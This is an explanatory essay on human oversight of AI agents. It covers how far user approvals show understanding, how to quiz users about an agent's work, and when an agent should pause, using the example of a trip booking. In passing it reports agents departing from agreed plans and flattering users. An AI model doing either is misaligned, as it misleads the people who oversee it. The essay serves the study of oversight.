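The contrast with plans suggests that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal, while a permission prompt may contain one technical command out of dozens. A plan also contains more to disagree with. Most single commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a 97% approval rate isn't evidence of carelessness by itself. The planted commands are better evidence because every approval of one was a mistake.

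The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue or habit. It could also reflect a reasonable expectation, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has grounds to expect another. Or the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early, for instance by working faster. The post doesn't say whether the timing was random. Whatever the cause, an approval late in a session is poor evidence that the user read the prompt.

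A rough calculation suggests that a user's approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users approve 97% of all commands. The ratio of these rates is 0.89, so learning that someone clicked "Allow" should lower the odds that a command is dangerous by only about a tenth. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people in different settings.

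The experiment recorded what testers clicked, not what they thought the command would do, so it measures comprehension only indirectly. One tester might have understood that a command would delete files and approved it because the files weren't theirs. Another might have refused a command only because it looked unfamiliar. The artificial setting could also have shifted the result in either direction, since people may be less careful with a project that isn't theirs and more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

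Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automatic check, the default for many customers. It reported that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company had an interest in making manual approval look bad, and readers can't tell from the description "clearly dangerous" how easy the planted commands were to recognise. Anthropic was more cautious in the engineering post, where it wrote that the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The testers' low score is probably a fair warning about people who approve long runs of prompts, but it doesn't establish how an attentive user would do with a single important one.

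### Details that users never open

If the agent puts the word "non-refundable" only in a panel that the user has to expand, and the user never opens it, they can't have learned the refund terms from the screen. The unopened panel is then strong evidence of misunderstanding. Unopened panels rank low in general because users can often learn a fact elsewhere, and because they leave most details unopened whether or not anything has changed.

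*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Even these experts rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Some relied on indirect cues, such as an unusually long run, to notice that something was wrong. The developers did most of their checking afterwards, using four shortcuts they had developed to make it manageable.

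Developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. This is risky, because agents don't always follow their plans. Departures from an agreed plan or other expected course made up 11.5% of the failures in the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues collected. Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although several recognised that this depended on how good the tests were.

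Another shortcut was to skim summaries, lists of changes and the agent's explanations, looking for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust the agent when they worked with unfamiliar technology. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," but had also admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go." A system that judged understanding by counting opened files would have rated this developer highly, even though opening a file only gives a person the chance to understand it.

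These shortcuts suggest where users are most likely to misunderstand. A developer who has read the plan and the test results probably believes that the code matches both, so a system should look for places where the agent departed from the plan or where no test applies. The trip user's understanding is probably based on their original request, so they are more likely to be wrong about the refund terms, which have changed from that request, than about anything they never specified.

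Some developers were more careful than others. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read every line of code meant for a larger system. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that the developers mostly delegated small tasks, which a person can reasonably check at the end. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable, so developers may now rely on these shortcuts for larger tasks.

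### Silence and interruption

A user who says nothing may be satisfied, busy, asleep or completely wrong about what the agent has done. Users also don't always report problems when asked. Before Mittal and colleagues showed participants any scenarios, the failures that participants recalled covered only 14 of the 23 failure categories. After participants read the scenarios, at least one of them recognised each category from experience. Without prompting, nobody had mentioned an agent that flattered or apologised too much, although most of the participants who rated that failure had experienced it.

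A user may also be silent because they have switched on automatic approval. They no longer approve or refuse individual actions, so the system loses that source of evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

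Anthropic interprets this mainly as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users are still monitoring the agent, and their silence is mildly reassuring.

Both figures could also rise without users paying closer attention. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the shift may have come from people changing a setting they disliked. Anthropic mentions both possibilities. People who reach 750 sessions may also always have differed from those who gave up after ten.

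Users' reasons for interrupting an agent don't establish whether they understand what it is doing. Anthropic had Claude analyse a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). These categories don't separate users who corrected the agent after following its work closely from those who may have misunderstood it. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns pass without interrupting, so not interrupting on a single turn is almost worthless as evidence of whether a user understands.

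### Eye movements and other bodily signs

Eye tracking could show whether a user looked at the word "non-refundable", which a log of the screen's contents can't. But people can look at something without noticing it, as Sarter and Woods found when pilots in their study missed the disappearance of the glideslope indicator in front of them.

Pupil size and heart rate are less direct evidence of what a person believes. Both can change with mental effort, but pupil size also changes with light, and heart rate with physical exertion. The trip user is calm because they are mistaken, so a measure of strain might show nothing unusual. Sensors might be useful in a control room, but few people would wear one to book a flight.

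### Combining several signals

Most of these signals are weak, so a system should combine them. The standard method uses likelihood ratios. A signal's likelihood ratio is how often it occurs among users who have a comprehension gap, divided by how often it occurs among users who don't. A ratio of 1 means the signal is useless, and a higher ratio means stronger evidence of a gap.

Suppose that 10% of users at a certain point in a task have a gap, so the odds are 1 to 9. The system then observes two signals, very fast approval with a ratio of 2 and unopened details with a ratio of 3. All these numbers are invented. If the signals are independent, the system multiplies the odds by both ratios:

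`new odds = (1/9) × 2 × 3 = 6/9`

Odds of 6 to 9 are a probability of 6/15, or 40%. The starting probability matters as much as the signals. If half the users already had a gap, the same two signals would raise the probability to 86%. A starting probability of 50% would be too low for someone who has just returned to a purchase they never saw.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Among users who have a gap, those who approve quickly must be no more likely than the rest to leave the details closed, and the same must hold among users who have no gap. That is doubtful here, because a person in a hurry will do both. The effect is easiest to see by counting 1,000 imaginary users, of whom 100 have a gap:

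| Behaviour | Users with a gap (of 100) | Users without one (of 900) | Share of these users who have a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve very fast | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Leave the details closed | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Do both, if independent | 72 | 108 | 40% |
| Do both, if the two overlap as much as possible | 80 | 270 | 23% |

In the last row, every user without a gap who leaves the details closed also approves quickly. The second signal then adds no evidence of a gap, and the probability is 23%, slightly lower than for closed details alone. A system that assumed the signals were independent would report 40% and interrupt many users who understood. With five or six signals that all reflect hurry, it could report a probability near 100% on very little evidence.

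Dependence between signs could also make them stronger evidence together than their separate ratios imply. Users often ask "what is it doing now?", and they often approve payments quickly. But a user who asks and then approves a payment before the answer appears has authorised it just after admitting that they had lost track.

Real signals cluster. In one of the chatbot collections that Shaikh and colleagues studied, a turn had a 12% probability of addressing a misunderstanding overall, but a 30% probability if the user's previous turn had done so. In the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues examined, a session had a 51.9% probability of containing an objection to the agent's work if the previous session on the same project had contained one, and a 33.6% probability if it hadn't.

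The multiplication can still be valid when signals cluster. Two corrections caused by one lasting misunderstanding are each evidence of it, but a second correction from someone who corrects everything adds little to the first. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to know which users had misunderstood, then measure how often the signals occurred together among those users and among the rest. They would have to ask users what they believed, because inferring misunderstanding from behaviour would assume the link they were trying to test.

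## Testing understanding by asking the user

Asking users what they believe gives more direct evidence than watching what they do, and it can expose a false belief in someone who shows no sign of confusion. It also costs them time, and a badly worded question can give away its own answer. Researchers and designers have used four main methods:

| Method | Procedure | Cost to the user | How it fails |
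|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Ask how well they understand the task | A few clicks | Confidently mistaken users rate themselves highly |
| Factual probe | Ask a question whose answer is in the task record | A short interruption | The wording gives away the answer, or the question misses the fact they have wrong |
| Prediction | Ask what the agent will do next, then compare | A short interruption | The agent does something nobody could have foreseen |
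| Teach-back | Ask them to explain the situation in their own words, correct any mistakes and ask again | Up to several minutes | They repeat the words without grasping them |

### Stopping the task to ask questions

The best-tested method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a factual probe that Endsley developed for simulators. An experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict and blanks the displays. The operator answers questions about what is there, what it means and what will happen next, which are Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The experimenter then compares the answers with those of experts who know the full situation. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be clear and relevant, and each answer should be plainly right or wrong.

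*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. In one of these reviews, SAGAT detected an expected difference, such as one between experts and novices, in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used the method as intended, with proper freezes, enough participants and separate analysis of each question or level. Both figures could be too high if researchers tend not to publish studies that find no difference.

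The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM. The task keeps running and the displays stay visible while the operator answers one question at a time. The experimenter records how long each answer takes and whether it is correct. Someone who doesn't remember a fact but knows where to find it can still do well, which seems reasonable for an agent's user, who can open the trace. But SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies, and its scores partly reflect how busy people are. Operators can also put off a question until a quieter moment, so the method may miss the times when they understand least.

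Reviewers disagree about whether freezing disturbs the task. Some of those covered by Moens and colleagues describe SAGAT as intrusive and warn that a freeze may change both performance and awareness. Others found no effect on performance. In one review, none of the 11 studies that checked for harm from SAGAT found any, while six of 15 found that SPAM worsened performance or increased workload. However, a study of construction work found SPAM less intrusive than SAGAT. SPAM may be more disruptive in most settings because the operator has to answer while working, whereas SAGAT pauses the task.

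Freezing is impractical in most real work, but an agent can usually pause between steps. Writing the questions is harder. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise in which SAGAT questions appeared on staff members' screens twice a day, and notes that preparing them required advance knowledge of events. Nobody making a real booking knows in advance that the refundable fare will sell out, so a system would have to write its questions during the task and take the correct answers from the airline's booking.

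An experimenter hides the displays to find out what people already believe. In ordinary use, there is little reason to stop a user from looking up the answer. A user who opens the trace to answer a question about refunds, and finds the right answer, no longer has that gap in their understanding.

### Why people overrate their understanding

It would be much simpler to ask users whether they understand. The most common self-rating of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, which people complete after a task. They rate ten items from 1 to 7, and the researcher combines the totals as follows, in the version given by Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*:

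`SART = U − (D − S)`

`U` is the person's understanding, measured by three items on how much information they have, how good it is, and how familiar they are with the situation. `D` is the demand on their attention, measured by three items on how unstable, complex and variable the situation is. `S` is their supply of attention, measured by four items such as concentration and spare capacity. The score can range from −14 to 46.

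The formula can lower a user's score when their understanding improves. Suppose the trip user doesn't know about the purchase and gives ratings that add up to 17 for understanding, 6 for demand and 20 for supply. Their score is 17 − (6 − 20) = 31. When they learn that they may lose £540, the situation seems less stable and their demand rating rises to 15. If their other ratings stay the same, their score falls to 22, because the formula subtracts demand from a measure of awareness.

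Most studies in the reviews found no significant correlation between SART scores and probe results, although some found a moderate one. SART scores do correlate with workload and confidence. In one study where people rated their confidence in each probe answer, those with higher SART scores tended to be more confident but less accurate. Moens and colleagues report that people may rate their awareness more highly when a task has gone well, as the trip user might after seeing only the price.

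Self-ratings aren't always wrong. Wattearachchi and colleagues had 31 people use a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots around hazards, and found that SART and SAGAT scores correlated. Robots that entered a hazard stopped working, so people could see the consequences of their mistakes during the task, which may have made their ratings more realistic. The trip user has had no such feedback.

In medicine, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, or QuIC, measures both what a person knows and how well they think they understand. The first part has 20 questions with correct answers, based on what research participants should know under US regulations. In the second part, people rate their own understanding of 14 topics. Each part gives a score from 0 to 100.

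When 207 patients who had recently joined cancer trials completed the QuIC, their average knowledge score was 77.8 and their median self-rating was 89.3. The scales aren't directly comparable, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much patients overrated themselves, but the correlation between self-ratings and knowledge scores was only 0.25. The staff who had obtained the patients' consent weren't good judges either, as their ratings of patients' understanding correlated at 0.23 with the knowledge scores.

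The average also hid serious misunderstandings. Although 90% of the patients were satisfied with the consent process, 70% did not recognise that the treatment they were testing was unproven. A total score for a user's answers about an agent's work could similarly hide a wrong answer about refunds.

Experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil help explain why people overrate their understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the researchers taught participants to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then asked them to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked. They then answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

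Rozenblit and Keil found that participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Similarly, someone who has often had an agent book trips may feel that they know how it chooses a fare. People may also overestimate their understanding because they think they know whatever they could easily look up, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. If so, having a trace available might make users more confident even if they never open it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

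The illusion could lead users to overestimate how well they know when an agent will ask for permission. Asking people to explain something before they rate their understanding of it may help, since the attempt may reveal what they don't know. But the illusion doesn't explain every comprehension gap. The trip user is wrong about a simple fact, whether the agent has paid for a fare, because it changed while they were away.

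### Asking what the agent will do next

A user who can predict an agent's next step has a chance to prevent it. A system can test whether the user can do this by asking them to choose the next step from several possible actions, recording the answer and comparing it with what the agent does. In the robot study, perceiving the situation and projecting what would happen next played a key role in how well people guided the robots. This is some reason to include a question about what will happen next.

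Agents don't always behave predictably, so when a user wrongly predicts what an agent will do, the user may have misunderstood the agent or the agent may have done something unreasonable. A correct prediction may also be a guess. It is safer to ask about behaviour that the surrounding software controls, such as whether the agent can pay for a hotel without approval, because the answer is fixed before the agent acts.

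A follow-up question can help distinguish understanding from a lucky guess. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (Cho, 2026) describes a conversational agent that tests physics students. A student commits to a prediction about an everyday situation and explains it without technical vocabulary. The agent then quotes the student's words, changes one detail of the situation and asks what would happen. Some students abandon a correct idea at this point, which a single question would not have revealed.

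A system could question the trip user in the same way. If they predict that the agent will ask before paying for a hotel, the system could ask whether it would still do so if the hotel cost only £40. Their answer would show whether they think the agent always asks or does so only for large amounts. If the system changed the price and the dates together, it would be harder to tell which change led to a different answer.

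Cho also found that the testing agent tended to reveal whether an answer was right. It might praise a correct answer or move on more quickly after one. Giving the agent a list of forbidden phrases increased the praise. Cho replaced the list with a few permitted openings and the principle that replies to right and wrong answers must be indistinguishable. Cho then found no praise in 16 replies designed to attract it.

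All of this evidence comes from simulated students. Cho wrote their characters and the scoring rules, and the same family of models produced both sides of the conversations. The rules for wording questions are sensible, but Cho doesn't show that the test measures understanding in real people. An agent handling someone's money can stay neutral while the user answers, but it must then correct any mistake that could cost them money.

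### Asking users to explain it back

Teach-back combines a test with an explanation. A doctor explains something, asks the patient to say it back in their own words, then corrects any mistakes and asks again until the patient can explain it adequately. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends that doctors begin with a remark such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly." The remark presents the question as a test of the doctor's explanation, so patients are less likely to feel that the doctor doubts their intelligence. An agent could say the same before asking a user to describe a booking.

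Seely and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which medical residents believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Software could ask the question reliably, but judging a free-form answer would still be difficult.

Fink and colleagues' *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports a randomised trial of a version of teach-back with 575 patients awaiting planned surgery at seven US veterans' medical centres. Both groups used a computer-based consent process, but patients in the "repeat back" group could not sign until they had satisfactorily expressed the key points, as *Patient Perceptions of Surgical Informed Consent* explains.

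The patients who repeated the information back averaged 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for the others. The largest difference was among patients having surgery to clear a neck artery, who scored 73.4% with repeat back and 67.7% without it. Staff spent an average of 2.6 minutes longer obtaining consent and found the extra time acceptable.

The improvement of 3.2 percentage points is small, equal to less than one extra correct answer on tests of 23 to 26 questions. The trial was also unblinded, and staff who knew they would have to check a patient's understanding may have explained things more carefully. Even after giving a satisfactory account of the key points, patients got more than a quarter of the test wrong on average. Some of those questions may have covered details that patients didn't need to repeat, but the result is still a reason not to treat a good summary as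 proof that someone understands everything important.

A coding agent from Microsoft uses something close to teach-back. As Microsoft's *Comprehension Checkpoints* explains, the agent pauses before a medium- or high-impact task and shows the developer the task, the files it will affect and a summary of its approach. It then asks the developer to describe briefly what the change does. If the developer replies "ok", "go" or "do it", the agent asks for a more specific confirmation.

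Developers can skip the description by typing "reviewed, proceed". This is reasonable for someone who has already studied the plan, because summarising it would waste their time. But developers who type the phrase are only claiming to have read something, and people who click "Allow" out of habit could learn to type it out of habit too. The description may also be weak evidence, because a developer can paraphrase the summary on the screen without understanding it.

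After the change, the agent asks the developer where the new feature's entry point is, which test covers the main error, and what happens if something the code depends on fails. These questions are better because the developer has to connect the summary to the code, and someone can check the answers. They are useful for software the developer will have to maintain, and a bad change can often still be reversed at that stage. If the agent asked the trip user similar questions after paying, it would be too late to save the £540.

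The agent also looks for signs of misunderstanding between these checks. If a developer writes that something works but they don't know why, the agent asks what they think each part does. If they modify the same recently generated code three or more times, it suggests going back to the plan. It answers developers' questions with questions, and gives them a direct implementation only after they have shown that they understand. That might suit someone who wants to learn, but it would be very frustrating for someone who delegated the work to save time.

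Microsoft presents no evaluation of the checkpoints, so it is unclear how many developers type the escape phrase or switch to another tool, and whether those who answer the questions understand the code better.

### What a quiz on finished work measures

The description of the checkpoints begins with the claim that developers who delegate code without engaging with it "retain 17% less knowledge". The same figure appears in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), but there it applies to everyone who had access to AI, including people who engaged closely with the code.

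Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. All of them could search the web and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI. It tested whether they understood the ideas behind the library, could read code and could find errors.

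The people who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average. The paper gives this difference as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. *AI assistance coding skills*, Anthropic's summary of the same trial, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. AI did not make people significantly faster overall.

Everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time, so anyone judging by completed work would have concluded that the AI group understood the library better. The people who worked without AI also reported learning more, so in this case self-ratings correctly indicated which group had learned more. But participants gave those ratings after the quiz, which had presumably shown them some of what they didn't know.

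Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who delegated all the coding averaged 39%, while two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the comparison doesn't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. Results from other trials vary. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later, unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts.

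The quiz tested general knowledge of the Trio library that a programmer could use in future projects, but someone supervising an agent mainly needs to know the state of one task, such as whether the agent has released the code or deleted any data. A user who knows Trio perfectly could still be wrong about both. Knowledge of the library does matter when the user has to judge the quality of the work, since a developer who can't find errors in Trio code can't properly check an agent's use of it.

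The programmers also used a chat assistant, and most of them stayed closely involved in the work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less participation. That is plausible, but their trial didn't test it.

### Questions for the trip user

Suppose the user has just come back. The agent has paid £540 for the non-refundable fare and is comparing hotels, and it will pay for one on the same dates without asking. Each of these questions tests a belief that would affect what the user does next:

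| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| What has the agent paid for so far: nothing, the fare, the hotel, both, or not sure? | The fare | They don't know about the purchase |
| If your boss says no today, how much will cancelling the trip cost you? | £540 | They think the fare is refundable, or that the agent hasn't bought it |
| If you type nothing for the next ten minutes, what will the agent do? | Pay for a hotel | They expect it to wait for their approval |

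None of the questions contains the word "non-refundable" or mentions a £540 payment. The first has a "not sure" option so that users who know they don't understand don't have to guess. The second is about the user's own situation, so it tests appreciation as well as understanding. A user who gets the first question right and the second wrong knows about the purchase but not about its terms.

The second question needs the word "today" because a user who expects to have a hotel by the time their boss decides might otherwise sensibly give a higher figure. The QuIC had a similar problem. Some patients receiving standard treatment probably thought two questions about the whole trial were about their own treatment, so their answers counted as wrong even though they may have understood the trial.

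"Do you understand that your fare is non-refundable?" is a bad test question because it contains the answer and the easiest reply is "yes". Sarter and Woods saw a milder form of this problem when some pilots remembered the autothrottle only after a pointed question about it. Asking the fare question would still inform the user, but the system shouldn't record the "yes" as evidence that they understood.

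Three questions are a lot to ask about one booking, and the system can often leave some out. If the user has typed "hold that until my boss agrees", they would probably get the first question wrong, so the system can skip it. It can tell them about the purchase and its terms, then use the second question to check whether they understand what they stand to lose.

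## When the agent should pause

Asking users what they believe interrupts them, and waiting for the answer delays the task. A system therefore has to decide when a possible misunderstanding is worth a pause. It can do this at checkpoints, points in the task where it judges whether the user still understands what is happening. At most checkpoints, the agent should continue without pausing. Good times for a checkpoint are just before a payment and whenever the agent can no longer meet one of the user's conditions.

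### Acting, asking or waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read each email its user opened and could help schedule any meetings the email mentioned. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Based on that estimate, it filled in an appointment, asked the user first, or did nothing.

Horvitz compared these options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose that acting is better than doing nothing by an amount `b` when the user wants help, and worse by an amount `h` when they don't. The two options are equally good at this probability:

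`p* = h / (h + b)`

If an unwanted appointment window does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should open one only when it is more than 75% sure the user wants it. Asking first usually helps less than acting when the user wants the service, but annoys them less when they don't. Including this option typically creates two thresholds. The program waits below the lower one, asks between the two and acts above the higher one.

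The thresholds depend on the situation. LookOut should require more confidence before acting when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window does more harm then. It should require less if the user is in a hurry and would lose more without its help.

Horvitz also listed 12 principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, in which the user and the software can each take the lead, and several apply to pausing. Software should consider the user's attention when timing an interruption, ask questions to settle important uncertainties, and limit the harm from its bad guesses. When unsure, it should do less but do it correctly. LookOut followed the last principle by showing the whole week when it couldn't work out the day of a meeting.

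If LookOut did nothing, the calendar stayed as it was, but an agent in the middle of a task keeps going unless something stops it. Failing to ask can therefore cost the user £540.

### A rule for pausing

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for comprehension gaps. Let `g` be the chance that the user has a gap, `r` the chance that pausing closes it, `L` the loss that closing it would prevent, and `c` the loss caused by interrupting.

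If the agent carries on, the expected loss is `g × L`. If it pauses, the user pays `c` for certain, and still suffers the loss if they have a gap that the pause fails to repair. The expected loss is then `c + g × (1 − r) × L`. Pausing is better when this second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

`g × r × L > c`

With invented numbers, the rule gives different answers for two steps in the trip:

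| Next step | Chance of a gap | Chance of repair | Loss avoided | Expected saving | Cost of interrupting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the non-refundable fare | 40% | 50% | £540 | £108 | £2 | Pause |
| Save a draft itinerary that the user can edit | 40% | 50% | £3 | £0.60 | £2 | Carry on |

For the fare, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a gap in the user's understanding is above about 0.7%, so the exact 40% figure hardly matters. A system needs almost no evidence of confusion to justify pausing before an expensive, irreversible purchase. For the draft, pausing isn't worthwhile even if the user certainly has a gap.

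Accurate detection matters most between these extremes. Suppose a mistake would take £15 worth of the user's time to fix. If the chance of a gap is 40%, pausing saves an expected £3, which is more than the £2 it costs, so the agent should pause. If the chance is 23%, as in the earlier example where the signals overlap as much as possible, pausing saves an expected £1.73, so the agent should carry on.

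The user loses the £540 only if their boss refuses the trip. If that happens one time in four, the expected loss is £135 and the saving from a pause falls to £27, which still justifies pausing. The chance of repair depends on timing, since a pause after the payment is too late to save the £540. Some losses, such as the embarrassment of a badly worded email, have no obvious price, so a designer may prefer a fixed rule that the agent always pauses before sending an email.

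The agent may also be a poor judge of when to apply the rule. *VeriOS* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing agents on screenshots of ordinary situations and of four kinds of trouble, including missing information and sensitive actions. The agents identified the situation correctly only 47% to 61% of the time, and an agent the researchers trained for this task reached 80%. Having the payment tool trigger the checkpoint is therefore safer than relying on the agent to recognise the need for one.

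### How often users should check

In *When Should Users Check?*, a CHI 2026 paper, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when an agent should ask users to confirm its work. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks. The participants mostly checked the work only at the end, and seven of them were dissatisfied with this. When something had gone wrong, they generally looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

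The researchers turned this pattern into a model. Each step has some probability of being right, and after one wrong step everything that follows is wrong too. Frequent confirmations take up the user's time, but rare ones leave more steps to search and redo. In outline, the expected time from one confirmation to the end of the task is:

`time to confirm + chance of an error × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work) + expected time for the rest`

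A program works backwards from the last step, choosing the next confirmation point that minimises the total. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the model placed a confirmation after nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time or less. When each step was right 99% of the time, it placed only one confirmation, at the end.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's confirmation points and once confirming only at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times. The extra confirmations cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

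Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early mistakes. The extra confirmations cut the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because people had to review only the most recent steps.

The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every pair of trials the researchers compared contained a mistake. At the accuracy they assumed for the agent, about a third of tasks would contain none, and extra confirmations only slow those tasks down. Also, the agent was working for 78% of the measured time. Participants had to sit through this, but a real user could do something else if the agent didn't need them until the end.

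The model covers only the agent's mistakes and assumes that a user who looks at a step can tell whether it is right. The user in the trip example might see a £540 fare in the basket, wrongly believe it is refundable and confirm it. The model also measures losses only in time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and other harms, and requiring confirmation before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

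Checking early also helps when the agent has misunderstood the user. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it partway through the task. On one benchmark, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal had a 0.40 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Learning it 10% of the way through raised this to 0.78, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 0.44. Details about what data to use still helped when supplied up to about halfway. Agents that received them 90% of the way through did worse (0.25) than agents that never received them (0.33).

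These results support settling the user's conditions at the start. However, a system that checked only then would have missed the trip user's problem, which arose later.

### What interruptions cost

The invented £2 cost of a pause may be too low. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites an experiment in which notifications that arrived during a task made people take up to 27% longer, make up to twice as many errors and feel up to twice as anxious. It also cites studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to resume interrupted work. If the trip user's time is worth £20 an hour, 25 minutes costs about £8. That is still far less than the £108 that pausing before the fare would save, but it is too much to justify a pause for the £15 mistake.

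Interruptions are less disruptive at breakpoints, where a person moves from one unit of activity to the next. For a programmer, a small breakpoint might be switching from editing code to testing it, and a large one might be leaving the code to put on music. Iqbal and Bailey's earlier experiments found that interruptions were less disruptive at larger breakpoints. One explanation is that mental effort briefly drops at these moments. *From Lab to Field* (Maleck and Gross, 2026) describes automatic systems for managing interruptions as based on the same idea, that interruptions disrupt people less when their mental load is low.

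Oasis monitors a person's computer activity and holds back notifications until a suitable breakpoint. An agent could do the same, because it doesn't have to contact the user the moment it stops. It must stop before the payment, but the message can wait until the user finishes a paragraph or leaves a meeting, unless the fare is about to disappear.

Sometimes the user is already waiting for the agent. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of agents about waits of up to several minutes. Participants felt that watching the agent wasted their time, but switching to other work scattered their attention. The researchers built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and suggests ideas to explore. Users can also ask Sidecar questions without interrupting the agent.

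Sixteen people made short videos or small web applications with and without the panel. They spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without it and 13% with it. Six noticed decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One of them said that without the panel, "the first time I really understood what the agent is doing" was when they saw the interface it had built. But the median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, partly because people had to work out how the suggestions related to the agent's work. One designer saw details of an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent.

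Pu and colleagues measured understanding only by asking the 16 participants about it. All of them worked for a large technology company, and the tasks had little at stake. A panel like this seems useful for decisions the user can easily change later. It wouldn't have helped the trip user, who had gone away, and it doesn't stop the agent from paying.

Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask also reduces interruptions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They counted each question as one point of burden, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided asking it. Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut this burden by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions.

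This suggests that agents can often skip questions without much harm. Zhang and colleagues count a question as avoidable if the agent can look up the answer, but that filter would be wrong for comprehension gaps. An agent can always look up what cancelling a fare would cost, so the filter would discourage it from asking the user, even though the question is meant to find out whether the user knows. An agent that has used up its allowance of questions also goes ahead without asking. Zhang and colleagues exempt confirmations that the service requires, and a pause before a payment needs the same exemption.

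### How to pause safely

Stopping at the wrong moment can leave the user worse off. If the agent has bought the outbound flight but not the return, the user has paid for half a trip. Before it stops, the agent should finish or undo anything half-done, for instance by completing a file transfer or releasing seats it has reserved. Neither option is safe with the flights, because finishing costs more money and the airline won't refund the first ticket. The agent should therefore treat both flights as a single purchase and check the user's understanding before paying for either.

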